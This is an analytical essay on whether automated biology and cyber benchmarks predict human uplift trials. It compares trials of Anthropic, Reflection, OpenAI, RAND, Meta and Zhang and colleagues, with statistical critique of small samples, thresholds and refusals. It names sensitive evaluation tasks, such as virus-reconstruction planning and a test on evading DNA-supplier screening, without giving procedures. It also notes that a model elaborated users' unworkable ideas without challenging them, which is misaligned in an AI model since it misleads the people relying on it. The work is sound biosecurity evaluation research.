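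Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols without a human participant, giving it more tools than the participants had. Graders marked these protocols with the same rubric. They averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the 4.3 averaged by participants who used the model, and ranked between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of those participants' protocols.

PhD-level biologists working with Mythos Preview did about as well on average as the model did alone, which is what we would expect if people mostly copy the model's answers. Individual results varied, though. The model's best attempt ranked at the 83rd percentile of the twelve users, so about two of them did better than that attempt, and others did worse than the model's weakest.

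The five solo runs amount to a small benchmark made from the trial task. Their result was within 0.3 critical failures of the human result, and the two could be compared without converting between different kinds of test scores. The runs still required expert graders, and the extra tools may have given the model an advantage. More importantly, the comparison covers only one model. With solo runs for the other four, Anthropic could check whether the models that do better on the task alone are also the ones whose users do better.

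### Which benchmarks match the trial

The second long-form task ranks all five models in the same order as critical failures do. Mythos Preview is best on both, followed by Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.7. VCT and the creative biology questions reverse the order of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The first long-form task matches the critical-failure ranking least well, because it places Mythos Preview behind both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.

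Scores on the long-form tasks may track this trial's results because each task requires the model to write laboratory protocols, as the trial's participants do. In the card for a later model, Opus 4.8, Anthropic gives separate scores for the two parts of each task, design and protocols, which are multiplied to give the overall score. On the second task, Mythos Preview scored 1.00 for design and 0.94 for protocols, so its overall score of 0.94 reflects protocol writing alone. On the first task, it scored 0.90 for each part, which gives 0.81. The second task may therefore fit the trial better because, at least for the latest models, only the protocol score still varies.

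But the perfect match depends on a small gap between two models. On the second task, Opus 4.5 scored 0.912, while Opus 4.6 scored 0.90 in its own card and 0.91 in the card for Mythos Preview. A difference of 0.002 to 0.012 between the best results of several attempts could easily be noise. The trial's ranking of these two models could also be noise, so the agreement between the two rankings is very weak evidence that the task predicts the trial's results.

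Gains on the second task are also a poor guide to how much critical failures will fall. Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, the score rose by 19 points while critical failures fell by 2.8, or about 0.14 per point. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the score rose by 4 points while critical failures fell by 2.3, or almost 0.6 per point. Applying the first rate to Opus 4.6's result would have predicted about 6.0 critical failures for Mythos Preview instead of the actual 4.3, missing three quarters of the improvement.

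This error is to be expected as a benchmark nears saturation. VCT is further from saturation. Its score rose by 9 points from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the largest gain between neighbouring models in the table with published VCT scores, and users also did much better with Mythos Preview than with Opus 4.6. If VCT keeps rising with the trial results, it may be the more useful benchmark for future models, but one large step is not enough to show that.

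### A stricter threshold

Anthropic used two thresholds when it tested Opus 4.5, the ratio of 2 and an average below 4.5 critical failures, a quarter of the 18 possible. It called both highly conservative, since one critical failure is enough to ruin a protocol, and said it might revise them.

In the card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the limit on critical failures from 4.5 to 1.8, a tenth of the total. After consulting experts, it concluded that 1.8 better represented the difficulties of carrying out a complex protocol in a laboratory. It did not mention the threshold for the ratio when explaining the change.

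The new limit made no difference for Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6, but it did for the next model in the trial, Mythos Preview. Its users averaged 4.3, which would have crossed the old limit but was far from the new one. The model working alone scored 4.0, which would also have crossed the old limit. Anthropic published the new limit two months before it published these results, so there is no sign that it changed the limit to accommodate them. Even so, the pass-or-fail results alone don't show the largest improvement since Opus 4.5.

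The stricter limit is easier to defend as a measure of danger. Suppose that each of the 18 possible failures occurs independently and with the same probability. At an average of 4.5, that probability is 25%, and the share of protocols with no critical failures is

0.75¹⁸ ≈ 0.6%

or about one in 180. At an average of 1.8, the probability is 10% and the share is 0.9¹⁸, about 15%, or one in seven. So a group could cross the old threshold while almost nobody in it wrote a workable protocol. In reality, failures probably cluster in the weaker protocols, which would leave more protocols with none, but the contrast between the two thresholds would remain large.

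The old limit was more useful as an early warning, because it would have drawn attention to a rising trend while workable protocols were still rare. Anthropic could have kept both limits, using 4.5 as a reason to investigate and 1.8 as a sign of serious danger. The averages are much more informative than either limit for comparing the trial with benchmarks.

### Benchmarks in place of the trial

Anthropic's cards for Opus 4.8 (May 2026) and Mythos 5 (June 2026) do not list the protocol trial among their evaluations, for different reasons.

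For Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran no human trials at all and used only automated tests. It reasoned that Opus 4.8 was no more capable than Mythos Preview, which it had already judged to fall short of the more severe danger level, so there was no need to repeat what it called "resource-intensive evaluations requiring human participants". The scores support the first part of this argument:

| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
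|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 0.483 | 0.574 | 0.470 |
| Long-form task 1 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Long-form task 2 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Mean critical failures | 6.6 | 4.3 | not tested |

Anthropic used benchmarks in place of a trial for Opus 4.8. It inferred only that a model with lower scores than Mythos Preview would not help people more than Mythos Preview did, and it did not forecast how much Opus 4.8 would help them. Opus 4.8 scores very close to Opus 4.6 on these three benchmarks, so a forecast from the table, which nobody has checked, would be about six or seven critical failures, clearly worse than Mythos Preview's result.

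The inference seems reasonable for this pair of models. Their VCT scores differ by 10 points, compared with less than one point between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 also did worse than Mythos Preview on seven of nine general life science tests, the same on one and better on one. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 with blocking classifiers, so a mistake about its capabilities would have had less serious consequences.

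But the benchmarks did not all agree. Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on one measure of predicting how biological sequences behave, and on a test about evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. On the second test, Opus 4.8 succeeded in seven of ten cases and Mythos Preview in none. Anthropic believes that the automated grader wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview, and says that it does not rely on this test for its decisions. Both explanations may be correct, but they show how much a conclusion drawn from benchmark scores can depend on judgement, because Anthropic had to decide which scores to believe.

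There is also some tension with Anthropic's approach to Opus 4.6 three months earlier, when it relied mainly on trials and expert testing because its benchmarks for the more severe danger level were largely saturated. The two positions are compatible if the benchmarks can no longer show that a model is safe but can still show that one model is weaker than another. This requires the benchmarks to separate the models and rank them by how much they help people. VCT still separates them, but only more human trials could establish whether its ranking matches how much they help people.

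Mythos 5 was more capable than Mythos Preview, so Anthropic could not use the earlier results as an upper limit. Anthropic ran other exercises with human participants, but not the protocol trial. For known biological weapons, it listed the long-form tasks, VCT, the DNA-screening test and expert testing.

The most likely reason is that the protocol trial could no longer change a decision. Anthropic had used it on Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 to test for the more severe danger level, which concerned help to state weapons programmes. By the time of Mythos Preview, Anthropic had a new policy with separate thresholds for known and novel weapons, and it classed the trial as evidence about known weapons. It already applies the safeguards for known weapons to its most capable models by default. Anthropic explains in the Opus 4.8 card that it has therefore prioritised better tests for novel weapons over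 improving its tests for known ones. Its assessment of a later model, Mythos 5.1, also focused on novel weapons.

This is a sensible way to spend a safety budget, but it ends the series just as its results were becoming most useful. The new exercises cannot continue it because they use different tasks and groups. In one, five teams of three people planned a catastrophic scenario with Mythos 5. Anthropic reports how much uplift participants felt they got and what experts thought of the plans, but describes no control group. In another, pairs of biologists and AI specialists worked on a defensive problem in plant biology. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist did better than all three teams with one. Anthropic considered this its strongest single sign of capability relevant to novel weapons, but every team had the model, so this exercise does not measure uplift either.

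For Mythos 5, Anthropic ran its benchmarks for known weapons on the same earlier, helpful-only version that it used in the human trials. This removed the mismatch between benchmark and trial versions, but the Mythos 5 card no longer included the protocol trial. Anthropic did not directly compare the earlier version with the final Mythos 5, although it expected the two to have broadly similar capabilities.

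## Trials that compared two models, or tested one

Apart from the protocol series, most developers' trials cover only one or two models. Testing two models can't show how uplift changes across a benchmark's range, but results from several pairs can be combined. If the model with the higher benchmark score was also the more helpful one in each of five separate pairs, chance alone would produce that result only one time in 32. Few pairs are useful for this, because the two models must clearly differ in both benchmark score and trial result.

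### Creative biology with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6

Anthropic's creative biology trial tested whether a model could raise well-trained researchers to the level of world-class experts. Anthropic recruited twenty people with PhDs in molecular biology and gave them up to 20 hours over three days to write a detailed report on a novel biological workflow. Some used Claude, with web search and extended thinking, and the control group had only the internet. Several experts, including former government staff, graded the reports independently.

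The assisted participants scored about twice as high as the control group. Anthropic had set a threshold in advance that required both a significant difference between the groups and some participants who fully succeeded at the task. The results did not meet the second requirement, because the graders did not broadly consider any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed.

Anthropic found no statistically significant difference between people who used Opus 4.6 and those who used Opus 4.5. On SecureBio's creative biology questions, the nearest automated equivalent, the score rose from 0.524 to 0.603, a gain of 15%. Uplift seems to have stayed the same while the benchmark score rose, but the trial was too small to establish that.

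Anthropic does not say how many people used each model. If the twenty participants formed three equal groups, each had about seven people. Suppose that the control group averaged 20 marks out of 100, that Opus 4.5's users averaged 40, and that individual scores had a standard deviation of 15. If assisted scores rose in proportion to the benchmark, Opus 4.6's users would average 46. The margin of error on the difference between two groups of seven would be

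2.18 × 15 × √(1/7 + 1/7) ≈ 17

where 2.18 is the 95% multiplier for groups of seven. A trial like this would find a true improvement of 6 marks statistically significant only about one time in ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, Anthropic would need about 100 people per group.

"No significant difference" therefore doesn't mean that the two models helped equally. If the two averages in this example were identical, the result would still be compatible with a true difference of up to 15 marks in either direction. To show that two models are equivalent, researchers have to decide in advance on the largest gap that wouldn't matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit in both directions. For a limit of 5 marks, that would take about 70 people per group, even if the averages were identical.

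The benchmark gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is also uncertain. It was 0.079, and in the card for the Claude 4 models, Anthropic gave error margins of 0.08 to 0.10 for scores on these questions. The two models may not really differ on either measure, and if they don't, comparing them can't show whether benchmark scores predict trial results.

### Scenarios with Mythos Preview and its successors

Anthropic ran a different trial for Mythos Preview. Ten PhD-level biologists with no background in biological weapons or biodefence had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological scenario with the model's help. Anthropic describes no control group and gives no scores. External experts graded the plans and considered the results consistent with those from earlier generations of models. They judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

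Yet Mythos Preview scored higher than Opus 4.6 on most of the biology benchmarks, including VCT and both long-form tasks, though not on the DNA-screening test. It also showed a moderate gain on a new test of predicting and designing biological sequences. The protocol trial suggested progress too, since Mythos Preview's users had fewer critical failures than Opus 4.6's users, but the other human trial did not.

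One likely reason is that the tasks require different things from a model. The protocol trial uses a published method, so better recall and synthesis of the literature should help. The scenario trial depends more on judging which ideas would work, and graders found cases where the model elaborated a participant's unworkable idea without challenging it. Automated benchmarks don't include a user who proposes unworkable ideas, so a model's scores can improve without the model getting better at challenging them.

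The other possible reason is that the scenario trial could not detect moderate progress. Anthropic was looking for at least one plan that the model had substantially improved and that someone could credibly carry out, so the outcome would have been the same if every plan had improved from very poor to poor. The comparison with earlier models is also based on the graders' impressions, which are hard to relate to a benchmark score.

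Anthropic changed the format again for Mythos 5, using teams of three, and added a trial in chemistry. Seven PhD chemists worked with the model and three worked with only the internet. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" over the control group but gives no scores and does not say whether "significant" means statistically significant. Even a trial with ten people can produce a statistically significant result. There are 120 ways to choose three people from ten, so the three control participants would get the three lowest scores by luck only one time in 120. Anthropic's automated tests for this model all concern biology, so there is no chemistry benchmark to compare with the result.

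Mythos 5 also shows how a benchmark score can fall for reasons that may not matter to users. It scored 0.77 and 0.91 on the long-form tasks, below Mythos Preview's 0.81 and 0.94, and its VCT score was almost unchanged, but Deloitte's testers judged it more capable overall. Anthropic says the long-form scores fell because, compared with Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 writes shorter answers and often leaves out small steps that earn marks. Unlike an automated grader, a person can ask for a missing step.

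Anthropic has run its plant biology exercise with two models. With Mythos 5, the two best teams had no plant disease specialist. With Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic considers modestly more capable, teams with a specialist did slightly better than those without. If help were measured by how far a model closes the gap between generalists and specialists, the newer model would look less helpful. But each round had only five or six teams, so the reversal could easily be due to who took part.

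### Beam against Kimi K3

In November 2026 the developer Reflection released Beam, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run). Reflection compared people using Beam with people using Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The comparison did not include a group without a model.

The 20 participants had no science background and no more than an undergraduate education. An outside firm recruited them, and aliases hid which model each person had. Using only their assigned model, they had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a virus that scientists had reconstructed before. An expert marked each plan on 14 weighted items, which made up 80% of the composite score. The other 20% depended on how far the plan got through the necessary stages.

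| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Human trial** | | |
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Mean composite score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Median composite score | 0 | 0 |
| Participants who scored above zero | 1 | 2 |
| **Automated tests** | | |
| General molecular biology | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| Advanced biology problems | 37.9% | 47.9% |
| VCT, text-only questions | 52.0% | 50.5% |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 61% | 60% |
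| DNA-screening task | 27.9% | 46.2% |
| High-risk biology requests refused | 64.6% | 35.9% or less |

Kimi K3's users had the higher mean, which agrees with the three capability tests on which Kimi K3 led by at least 10 points. The models were roughly level on VCT and the human pathogen test, the two tests closest in subject to what participants had to do. Beam scored higher on both, but by less than two points, which on VCT amounts to fewer than two of the 107 text-only questions.

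The difference in the human results is just as fragile, because one Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. The averages imply that the other successful Kimi K3 user scored about 10 and the one successful Beam user about 4. If each person would have scored the same with either model, randomly dividing these 20 people into two groups of ten would give means at least 6.2 points apart about 47% of the time. The trial gives almost no evidence about which model helped more, so it can't show whether any of the benchmarks predicted the result.

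The task was too hard for these participants. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero, so the trial could not distinguish a model that gave them no help from one that got them partway to their first mark. An easier task, or partial credit for each item, would have produced more information from the same people.

Refusals may also have affected the result. In an automated test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests and Kimi K3 refused at most 35.9%. Reflection tested a pre-launch version of Beam, which it does not describe as helpful-only, and does not report how often the model refused participants' requests. Beam's users may therefore have scored lower because the model knew less or because it refused to answer. The trial can't separate these two causes, and a knowledge benchmark would predict only the first. Refusals are also weak protection in an open-weight model, because someone with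 the necessary skills can retrain it to remove them.

### What a trial without a control group can measure

Researchers can find out which of two models gives more uplift by comparing them directly, because subtracting the same control score from both averages would not change the difference between them. To test whether a benchmark ranks models correctly, they could leave out the control group and spend the money on more participants or another model. All the groups would have to do the same task under the same conditions.

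This design has no control group working without a model, so it can't measure either model's uplift or the ratio between the two. If people without a model would have averaged 5 points on Reflection's task, Kimi K3 raised the average by 1.6 points and Beam lowered it by 4.6. If they would have averaged zero, Kimi K3 raised it by 6.6 points and Beam by 0.4.

Low assisted scores limit how large the uplift could be, since a control group can't score below zero. In this sample, average uplift was at most 0.4 points with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. That gives some support to Reflection's conclusion that neither model offers material uplift to novices, but the conclusion goes further than the data. One of the ten Kimi K3 users scored 56, apparently out of 100. The 95% interval for the share of similar people using Kimi K3 who would score that high runs from under 1% to about 45%. For misuse, an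 occasional success may matter more than the typical result, and without a control group we can't tell whether this person needed the model to do that well.

Reflection judges a release by how much risk it adds to what is already available. Anyone can already download Kimi K3, so for that purpose it is a more relevant baseline than the internet alone. But this baseline changes whenever someone releases a stronger open model. A series of such comparisons could show that each new model adds little to the one before, even while the total uplift keeps growing.

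### Two trials from 2024

In January 2024 OpenAI published a trial of GPT-4 that is still widely cited. The participants, 50 biology experts and 50 students, answered questions about creating a biological threat. Some had only the internet, and others also had GPT-4. OpenAI used a research version of the model that was less likely to refuse.

| Average gain with GPT-4, on a 10-point scale | Experts | Students |
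|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant. The trial tested only one model, so it can't show whether uplift rises with benchmark scores. It also predates VCT, which SecureBio published in 2025. Researchers could in principle run GPT-4 on newer benchmarks, and it would be a useful low-scoring case because most of the models in later trials already exceed expert scores. But the task differed from those in all later trials, so GPT-4's gains would not be directly comparable with theirs.

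The more useful comparison is between the two types of user. With the same model, experts gained about three and a half times as much accuracy as students. The estimates are too uncertain to establish that this difference is real. If it is, it suggests that the choice of participants can matter as much as the choice of model, and a benchmark score would not reflect that at all. Even with this uncertainty, the results show why researchers shouldn't combine a trial of novices on one model with a trial of experts on another and attribute the difference to the models.

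In a trial that RAND, an American research organisation, published the same year, 36 people planned biological attacks as an exercise. A control group had only the internet, and the others also had one of two language models, which RAND did not name. The group with one model scored slightly below the control group and the group with the other scored slightly above it, but neither difference was statistically significant. Even if neither model had any effect, the control group would have scored between the other two a third of the time.

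RAND did not name the models, so nobody outside the study can match either result to a benchmark score. If it had, this would have been one of the earliest trials to compare two identifiable models against a common control group. Participants used public versions with safeguards on, and had trouble with refusals. The small effects may therefore reflect the models' refusals in 2023 more than their capabilities.

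### Which developers have published trials

By late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Reflection and possibly other developers had published numerical results from a biology trial. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists only Anthropic's acquisition trial. It probably omits OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 because it covers only the models current at the time.

| Developer | Published human trials |
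|---|---|
| Anthropic | Several biology trials with numbers since 2025, but none for some recent models |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 trial with numbers in 2024; none listed in July 2025 |
| Reflection | Beam against Kimi K3 in 2026, with numbers but no control group |
| Meta | Mentions a biology trial of Llama 4 (2025) but gives no results |
| Google DeepMind, xAI | None listed in July 2025; both publish automated biology tests |
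| DeepSeek, Zhipu AI | None listed in July 2025 |

The entries for the last four developers could be out of date, because they come from a July 2025 list. Meta's case shows that a developer can run a trial without publishing the results, which leaves people outside the company unable to check a benchmark against it.

Some models without a published trial have high benchmark scores. Reflection ran the text-only part of VCT on 13 open-weight models. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, scored highest at 56.4%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro tied with Beam at 52%. Because the weights are public, outside researchers could run trials on these models without the developers' permission. They could also compare several models in one trial, using the same participants and task, which is the evidence most needed to tell whether benchmark scores predict how much models help people.

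Anthropic has published the most trials but no longer runs them on every model. It lists automated biology evaluations but no uplift trial for Opus 5, released in July 2026. By September, it had said it may skip uplift trials for any model that doesn't advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment of the risk.

The rule saves money, but it makes it harder to tell whether benchmark scores predict uplift. If only the most capable models get trials, their scores will mostly be close together near the top of the range. Noise in a trial with ten people per group can easily hide small differences between those models. Running a trial of a clearly weaker model would be one of the best ways to test whether the benchmark tracks uplift.

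### Cyberattacks

In cybersecurity, developers publish many automated scores and very few human trials. Reflection tested Beam on 50 hacking challenges, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. Reflection calls the longest of these a "meaningful proxy for cyber-offensive uplift", but no people took part, so the tests measure what the model can do by itself.

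In 2024, Meta published a human trial of its model Llama 3 405B, along with automated cyber benchmarks. It asked 62 of its employees, half of them experienced in hacking, to attempt two simulated attacks of similar difficulty. They had only the internet for the first and could also use the model for the second. Neither the experienced nor the inexperienced group did significantly better with the model.

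Each person served as their own control, which removes differences in skill between groups and makes better use of a small sample. But everyone used the model second, so practice from the first attack could have made it look more helpful than it was, and tiredness could have made it look less helpful. Meta could have avoided this by giving half the participants the model in the first round. The trial also tested only Llama 3 405B, so it can't show whether models with higher benchmark scores give more uplift.

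## Novices answering the benchmark questions with a model's help

In the trials that Anthropic, OpenAI and Reflection ran, participants did a different task from the one the benchmarks tested. When the two results disagree, benchmark scores may not predict uplift, or the tasks may just have been too different. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by giving people the benchmark questions, with or without models to help. The data company Scale AI ran the study with SecureBio and researchers at two universities.

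Using a benchmark's own questions as the trial task gives its scores the best chance of predicting uplift. The copying formula, *d* × (*m* − *h*), uses *m*, the score a model would get alone on the trial task. A benchmark score is usually only a guess at *m*, but here it measures *m* almost directly. If scores can't predict uplift on the same questions, they are unlikely to predict it on a different task. Success on the same questions, however, wouldn't show that scores can predict uplift on other tasks. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, points out that the study tests knowledge retrieval, reasoning and protocol design, not physical execution.

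### Participants and tasks

The study had two groups of novices. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, psychology and film, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between using models and using only the internet, so each person served as their own control. Another 47 people, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python, did the longer coding tasks. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned each of them to one condition, and most did a single task.

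| Task set | Subject | Tasks | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Virology troubleshooting | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work with pathogens | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Laboratory techniques | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | Practical biology research | 28 | 1.5 hours |
| World Class Biology | Biological research | 20 | 6 hours |
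| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 18 | 4 hours |
| ABC-Bench | Multi-step coding tasks | 3 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | Multi-step design task | 1 | 13 hours |

The ten people in the first group gave all the answers to the first six sets, which is a small sample for drawing conclusions about novices in general. Some participants in both groups had also evaluated language models before, so they may have been better than most beginners at getting useful answers from a model.

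The two tests with names like VCT's use the same all-or-nothing marking, and each question lists four to ten statements. Someone guessing at random would get a four-statement question right one time in 16, and a longer one less often. Zhang and colleagues also scored VCT and these two tests by how many changes would turn each answer into the right one. Assisted participants did better on that measure too, so their advantage doesn't depend on the all-or-nothing marking.

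### How large the uplift was

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure appears to be a ratio of odds (right answers divided by wrong ones), not of accuracies. They label the interval as an odds-ratio interval and say that models raised adjusted accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Multiplying the odds at 5% accuracy (1 to 19) by 4.16 gives an accuracy of 18%, which is closer to the reported 17% than the 21% that comes from multiplying the accuracy itself.

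The uplift ratio, which is the assisted group's accuracy divided by the control group's, is therefore about 3.5. If the control group's accuracy was exactly 5%, the interval corresponds to assisted accuracies between 12% and 27%, or uplift ratios between 2.4 and 5.3. Even the low end is a large gain. The study gives much better evidence that models from 2025 helped novices with this kind of question than the small developer trials do.

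The gains varied greatly between task sets. Assisted participants beat the control group on seven of the eight, but the size of the advantage depended on the task:

| Task set | Models alone | Control | Assisted | Difference | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-Bench, one of three tasks | – | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 points | 4.7 |
| Human pathogen test | 41.1% (average) | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 points | 4.0 |
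| VCT | – | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 points | 5.4 |
| Long-Form Virology | below 53.4% (average) | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points | 0.9 |
| LAB-Bench | 60.5% (best) | – | 42.2% | 42.2 points or less | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) | – | 27.8% | 27.8 points or less | – |
| Molecular biology test | 49.2% (best) | – | 25.3% | 25.3 points or less | – |

A dash marks a score that the paper shows only in a chart or not at all. The upper limits on the difference hold because a control group can't score below zero.

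Some of these results rest on few observations. The ABC-Bench task with the largest gain had fifteen participants, and its two averages match seven successes among nine assisted people and one among six controls. On another ABC-Bench task, both groups scored zero, so the measured uplift was zero regardless of what the models could do alone.

### Do tasks with higher model scores show more uplift?

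The published figures aren't enough to tell whether a model's benchmark scores predict how much it helps novices answer the questions. Only the human pathogen test has a model-alone score, a control score and an assisted score. Calculating a rank correlation would require at least the order of the scores on the other tests.

We can work out part of that order. The 30.9-point gain on the human pathogen test is larger than any possible gain on the molecular biology test or Humanity's Last Exam, and probably larger than the gain on LAB-Bench. LAB-Bench questions have one right option, so if the control group did at least as well as someone guessing among five options, it scored at least 20% and the gain was at most 22 points.

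The human pathogen test probably had the largest gain of these four sets, but its model-alone score of 41.1% is only the third highest. The rank correlation between model scores and gains would be anywhere from −0.8 to 0.4, depending on the order of the other three gains. That range may be too narrow, because 41.1% is an average over models and the two higher scores seem to come from the best model. If the best model scored above 60.5% on the human pathogen test, the correlation could be as high as 1.

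One pair of question sets allows a direct comparison. Models averaged 41.1% on the human pathogen test and 10.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, and users gained more from a model's help on the human pathogen test. We would expect this order if benchmark scores predict how much models help, but any two sets would fall in that order half the time by chance.

Even complete figures would leave open whether to measure the model's help by the difference between the two groups' scores or by their ratio. VCT has a smaller difference than the human pathogen test but a higher ratio, because its control group scored only 5.1%. With a score that low, the ratio is sensitive to single answers. If the control group answered about 60 VCT questions, it got three right, and a fourth right answer would have cut the ratio from 5.4 to 4.1.

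Scores also depend on how researchers count refusals. In a later comparison of models, SecureBio found that Opus 4 and GPT 5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in the human pathogen and molecular biology tests, but did very well on those they answered. A model that refuses 60% of the questions and gets 70% of the rest right scores 28% if refusals count as wrong and 70% if researchers leave them out. The second figure may better indicate what a persistent user can get. In this study, an automated reading of participants' notes found signs of a struggle with safeguards in only about a tenth of cases, and participants could ask another model if one refused.

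### The task with no uplift

Long-Form Virology resembles the long-form tasks whose scores best matched Anthropic's trials, but in this study it was the only set on which people with models did no better than people without them. The people with models scored slightly lower, though the difference was not significant.

The copying formula fits this result. The models' average was below 53.4%, and therefore below the control group's 58.2%, and people gain nothing on average by copying a source that does worse than they do. But that average was low partly because two of the four models tested refused most or all of the prompts, and Zhang and colleagues scored each refusal as zero. Without the refusals, *m* might have been well above *h*, and the formula would then have predicted a gain that didn't occur.

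A simpler explanation for the missing uplift is that Zhang and colleagues gave all the participants, including the control group, the published paper that describes the method behind the task. Finding that paper is one of the things a model would otherwise help with. Zhang and colleagues think that providing it turned the task from a literature search into an exercise in interpretation. The models working alone did not get the paper and had to find suitable literature themselves.

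The human and model scores also aren't strictly comparable. The instructions for participants accidentally left out a requirement that accounted for three of the ten marking criteria in the last part. Zhang and colleagues marked the human answers to that part on the other seven criteria, and the models' answers on all ten. Because of these differences, Long-Form Virology provides little evidence for or against the benchmark as a predictor. It does show that the choice of what to give the control group can remove most of the uplift, even when the models stay the same.

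### A high model score as a limit on uplift

The best model working alone often scored higher than novices who had models to help them. The size of this gap matters less for prediction than its consistency. If novices always scored 80% as high as the model did alone, a developer could predict their score by multiplying the model's benchmark score by 0.8.

The relationship between the models' scores and assisted novices' scores was not stable across these question sets. Assisted novices scored 41.3% on the human pathogen test, almost exactly the models' average, but 25.3% on the molecular biology test, about half the best model's 49.2%. Someone who assumed from the first result that novices match the models, and used the best model's score to forecast the second, would have overestimated the novices' score by 24 points. Using the models' average instead would shrink this error by an unknown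 amount.

Novices who rely on copying a model's answers can score at most roughly as high as the model. A better model won't necessarily raise their scores, because if they discard half the right answers, it may have little effect until they learn to trust it. Zhang and colleagues report that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

The model's own score is not a strict ceiling either, since assisted novices scored 27.8% on Humanity's Last Exam and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that working back and forth with a model helps on open-ended questions. They may be right, but the evidence is thin. The set had 18 questions, each answered by one participant, and 27.8% is what five right answers would give, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 54%. Zhang and colleagues also stopped collecting data on this set early because some participants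 found questions from it posted online in full.

Uplift also depended on how much time participants had. They recorded their best guess every 30 minutes. On most sets, scores rose over time for participants with models, while the control group's scores hardly changed. Stopping everyone after half an hour would have shown less uplift on those sets, even with the same questions and models.

### Predicting across tasks and predicting across models

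All these comparisons are between tasks, so they show whether a given group of models helps more with the tasks on which it scores higher. A developer with a new model wants to know whether it will help more than the last one did with the same task. The answers can differ, and higher scores can even go with more help in one comparison and less in the other.

Take two household jobs, bleeding a radiator and diagnosing a faulty circuit board. Most people can do the first without help and almost nobody can do the second. Suppose that users adopt a model's answer 80% of the time:

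| | Radiator | Circuit board |
|---|---|---|
| Householder alone | 70 | 5 |
| Older model alone | 80 | 40 |
| Uplift from older model | 8 | 28 |
| Newer model alone | 90 | 50 |
| Uplift from newer model | 16 | 36 |

Both models give less uplift on the job where they score higher, because people need less help with it. But on each job, the newer model scores 10 points higher than the older one and gives 8 marks more uplift. A researcher with only the older model's results might conclude that higher scores go with lower uplift, and so wrongly expect the newer model to give less.

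The opposite error is also possible. A benchmark could show exactly which tasks people get help with even if users gained no more from a newer model than from an older one. So a developer could not use the rank correlation across the eight sets to forecast the uplift from a new model, even if Zhang and colleagues had published every score and the correlation had been 1.

*CentaurBench* makes the comparison developers need, though without human users. It scored models on seven realistic work tasks, both on doing each task themselves and on writing advice for a weaker model that then did it. The two rankings were only modestly correlated. Differences between users can't explain the mismatch, because the weaker model was the same each time. The correlation for human users could be higher or lower, because a person can ask follow-up questions and check claims elsewhere, which the weaker model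 apparently could not do.

### What happens when people choose the model

Zhang and colleagues used enough models for a comparison of this kind, but they did not assign participants to particular models. Each assisted participant could use OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several others, as often as they liked and in any combination. They could also request research reports from Gemini Deep Research, up to once an hour, and did so on 37.5% of tasks. Claude Opus 4 was added halfway through, when Anthropic released it. Gemini 2.5 Pro received the most messages, 33.5% of the total.

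Letting participants use several models makes the study more realistic, because someone planning misuse could do the same. But it also means that most answers can't be traced to one model. About half of the assisted participants' records showed uncertainty about which model to believe. One participant looked for other evidence after Claude and Gemini contradicted each other on a VCT question. Neither model's benchmark score alone could have predicted that participant's final answer.

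Sorting answers by the model each participant used most wouldn't solve the problem, because people choose models for reasons connected with how well they will do. Imagine two equally good models, X and Y, and 100 questions, half easy and half hard. With either model, users get 80% of the easy questions right and 20% of the hard ones. They start with X every time but switch to Y on half of the hard questions, after getting stuck:

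| Final model | Easy questions | Hard questions | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 25 | 45 | 60% |
| Y | 0 | 25 | 5 | 20% |

Model X appears to be three times as helpful as model Y although they are identical. The bias would favour Y instead if the more capable participants preferred Y. Researchers can adjust for the question's difficulty and for who answered it, but not for everything that makes a person change models halfway through.

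Zhang and colleagues report a separate result for only one model, Opus 4. They checked whether its arrival had affected the study and found no significant effect. Only 11% of participants, or about six of the 57, used it, and they used it alongside other models. The check was reasonable for its purpose, but it can't show whether Opus 4 helped people more or less than its benchmark scores would suggest.

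The same limit applies to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial that appeared in the same month as this study. Hong and colleagues also let novices use models from several developers.

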